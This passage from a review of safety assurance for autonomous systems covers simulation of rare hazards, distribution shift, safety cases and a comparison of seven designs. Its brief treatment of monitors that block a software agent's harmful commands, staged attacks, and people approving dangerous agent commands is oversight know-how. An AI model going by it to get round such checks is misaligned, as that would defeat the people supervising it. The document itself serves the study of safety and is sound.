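In Müller and colleagues' review, 70 percent of the approaches used tests and collected evidence to support their safety claims, and 17.5 percent used mathematical proof. Some used more than one kind of argument. Almost a quarter assumed that the surroundings never change, and another 47 percent allowed for change but kept their models fixed. Only nine approaches updated their models during operation, and they updated only a map. The review stops in 2020, so it doesn't show whether newer work does better.

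Simulation also lets engineers concentrate on rare dangers. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a delivery robot in one crossing out of 10,000. Engineers simulate 3,000 crossings with this event, and the robot hits the pedestrian in 30 of them, or 1 percent. The estimated risk from this danger is 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one collision per million crossings. If they simulated ordinary crossings instead, they would need a million runs on average to see one such collision.

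The shortcut depends on knowing how often pedestrians step out. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the risk is ten times as high. The result covers only this danger, so engineers also need ways to find others. Müller and colleagues describe a method that begins with an unsafe command and looks for component failures that could cause it, discarding any that can't lead to harm. Another method inserts faults, such as a sensor value that never changes, into a model of the system and checks whether the model still meets its specification.

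A search like this shows how a system can fail, but not how often, unless the engineers know how likely the conditions for each failure are. The failures it finds also stop being a fair test once the engineers use them to improve the system. For example, Gu and colleagues use their monitor's errors to guide the writing of new training examples, so they need separate runs to measure whether the monitor has improved.

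### When conditions change

A result from one setting may not carry over to another. Chen and colleagues kept an email service out of Safety Sentry's training and then tested the model on it. Needless questions rose from about 5 to 16.5 percent, and missed questions from 5 to 7.7 percent. Most of the deterioration was therefore in needless questions, which are the safer kind of error. StepSafe's larger version has a J of 72.3 on one of its five benchmarks and 43.5 on another, so its average depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers included.

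An autonomous system should also recognise when conditions have moved outside those its designers tested. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature drops, rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot may not detect when conditions have passed its limit. It may also be unable to measure that limit directly. A car with the same problem might use the sensor for its automatic windscreen wipers to judge whether rain is too heavy for autonomous driving.

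Tests should therefore include approaching the boundary and crossing it in both directions. A robot that recognises snow too late keeps working in unsafe conditions, but switching modes with every flurry may also be dangerous, particularly if each switch hands control to a person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest preventing rapid switching by keeping the system in its "outside" mode for a minimum time.

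### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It connects test results to a claim about the real world. Suppose a hospital wants its robot to injure someone on no more than one in 100,000 passages through a door, and the developer reports 300,000 simulated passages without an injury. In the safety case, the developer also has to argue that the simulation resembles the wards, that the passages were independent and covered the relevant kinds of door, and that the robot can recognise a ward unlike those in the tests. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately.

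In the SACE guidance, the main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. This splits into one claim about its intended operating conditions and another about operation outside them. For the first, the developer must show that the list of hazards is adequate and that the design deals with each one. For the second, the developer must show that the system detects when it is leaving its intended conditions, makes the transition safely and has a strategy for minimising risk outside them.

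Hawkins and colleagues look for hazards by examining each decision in terms of what is true, what the system believes and what it could do. A robot that may have an object in its path can continue, slow down, go round or stop. Continuing is hazardous if the object is there, whether or not the robot knows. The same method could cover metareasoning if designers added "act without another check" to the options. The analysis would then include the case where somebody is behind the hospital door, the robot believes the space is empty, and it decides not to listen again.

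SACE takes an acceptable definition of "safe enough" as given rather than setting one, because the definition depends on law, ethics and public attitudes to risk. Hawkins and colleagues also note that the people who judge a risk are often not those who bear it. For example, automotive engineers decide whether a car's risk is acceptable, but its passengers and other road users are exposed to it.

Koopman and Widen argue that existing definitions of vehicle safety leave out too much. They say the car industry tends to reduce the risk from each hazard separately until none is unreasonable, and that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require calculating the total risk. If a car had 200 independent hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm on a trip, its total risk would be about one in 5,000 trips. UL 4600 recommends adding up the risks, but lets whoever writes the safety case define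 what "safe" means.

Even a correct total can leave out important aspects of safety. Koopman and Widen describe a recall of a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They argue that even if a study found that this reduced rear-end collisions and made driving safer overall, many people would still consider the risk unreasonable because the system breaks traffic law by design. They also note that 11 of the 74 incidents reported by the San Francisco fire department were near the small and disadvantaged Tenderloin district. A citywide average would hide this concentration.

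The safety case Koopman and Widen propose would therefore cover illegal behaviour and particular patterns of harm as well as total risk. They would also drop the usual restriction to "a given environment", because a driverless car has to respond safely even in unexpected places. SACE keeps the restriction in its definition, but partly addresses the objection by including a claim about operation outside the intended conditions. However, SACE covers only work done before deployment, while Koopman and Widen want developers to keep looking for new hazards throughout the vehicle's life.

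Fallbacks need the same scrutiny as normal operation. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and dragged them while pulling over. Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a crash, so anyone writing a safety case who assumed it was safe would have missed this danger.

### The seven cases side by side

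The table compares the main designs. "Test" here means the check the system applies before it continues.

| Case | What the system judges | Rule for "safe enough" | Who sets the limit | What happens when the test fails | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary rover | How severe each safety concern would be under each action | Keep severity and interference low | Designers, for the mission's operators | The resolver changes the rover's action | Simulation |
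| Self-driving car | Whether its driving model still fits the road | Lowest expected cost | Designers, through the costs | A handler or the driver takes over | Simulated route, road demonstration without measurements |
| Robot planning against the clock | Whether its plan is good enough to act on | Lowest expected cost, including planning time | Designers, through the cost of time | It keeps planning | Simulation, some proofs |
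| Aircraft collision avoidance | Whether the current course is still acceptable | Lowest expected penalty | Designers tune the penalties, regulators approve the system | It advises the pilots to change course | Large simulations built from radar records |
| Robot with a safety filter | Whether an action leaves a way back to safety | A limit on risk, or a trajectory that ends safely | Designers | It blocks the action or uses a fallback | Proofs, simulation, small physical tests |
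| Robot that asks a person | Whether its choice is clear, or how much autonomy to use | A target success rate, or lowest expected cost | Designers and supervisors | It asks or hands over | Statistical guarantees, simulation, small robot trials |
| Software agent | Whether a command is harmful or unauthorised | Written rules that a model interprets, or a risk threshold | Developers, users and their organisations | It blocks the command, asks or tries another way | Recorded runs, staged attacks, data from use |

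A shield's designer states the limit on risk directly, as a figure such as 1 percent. In the car, the planning robots and the collision avoidance system, the limit is implicit in the ratio between penalties. For the takeoff monitor in the runway-overrun example, the penalties implied a threshold of 0.4 percentage points of accident risk. A regulator or hospital manager could easily discuss that figure but would struggle to judge the two penalties that produce it. Designers who use penalties should therefore also publish the limits those penalties imply.

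Failure rates reported for different designs may refer to different things. A shield's limit applies to each action, so the total risk can grow with every step, whereas KnowNo's target applies to a whole task. Risk ratios for collision avoidance compare encounters with and without the system. Anyone comparing these figures must first convert them to the same unit, such as harm per hour of work.

In four of the seven cases, a person may have to act when the test fails, but researchers have rarely measured how well people do this. The best data on how people respond come from aviation, where many pilots don't follow advisories, and from coding agents, where testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The self-driving car simulation by Svegliato and colleagues allows 8 seconds to transfer control, but Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to steer steadily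 after taking over. They add that people who rarely need to intervene may lose the skill to do so.

The cases also differ in how quickly engineers can collect evidence. If a coding agent had a thousand users and took 300 actions a day for each, it would produce 300,000 actions a day. Many would be similar, so they would count as far fewer independent trials, and somebody would have to determine which were harmful. A planetary rover may cross a particular kind of slope only once, so its designers have to rely much more on simulation and on arguments that the simulation resembles the planet.
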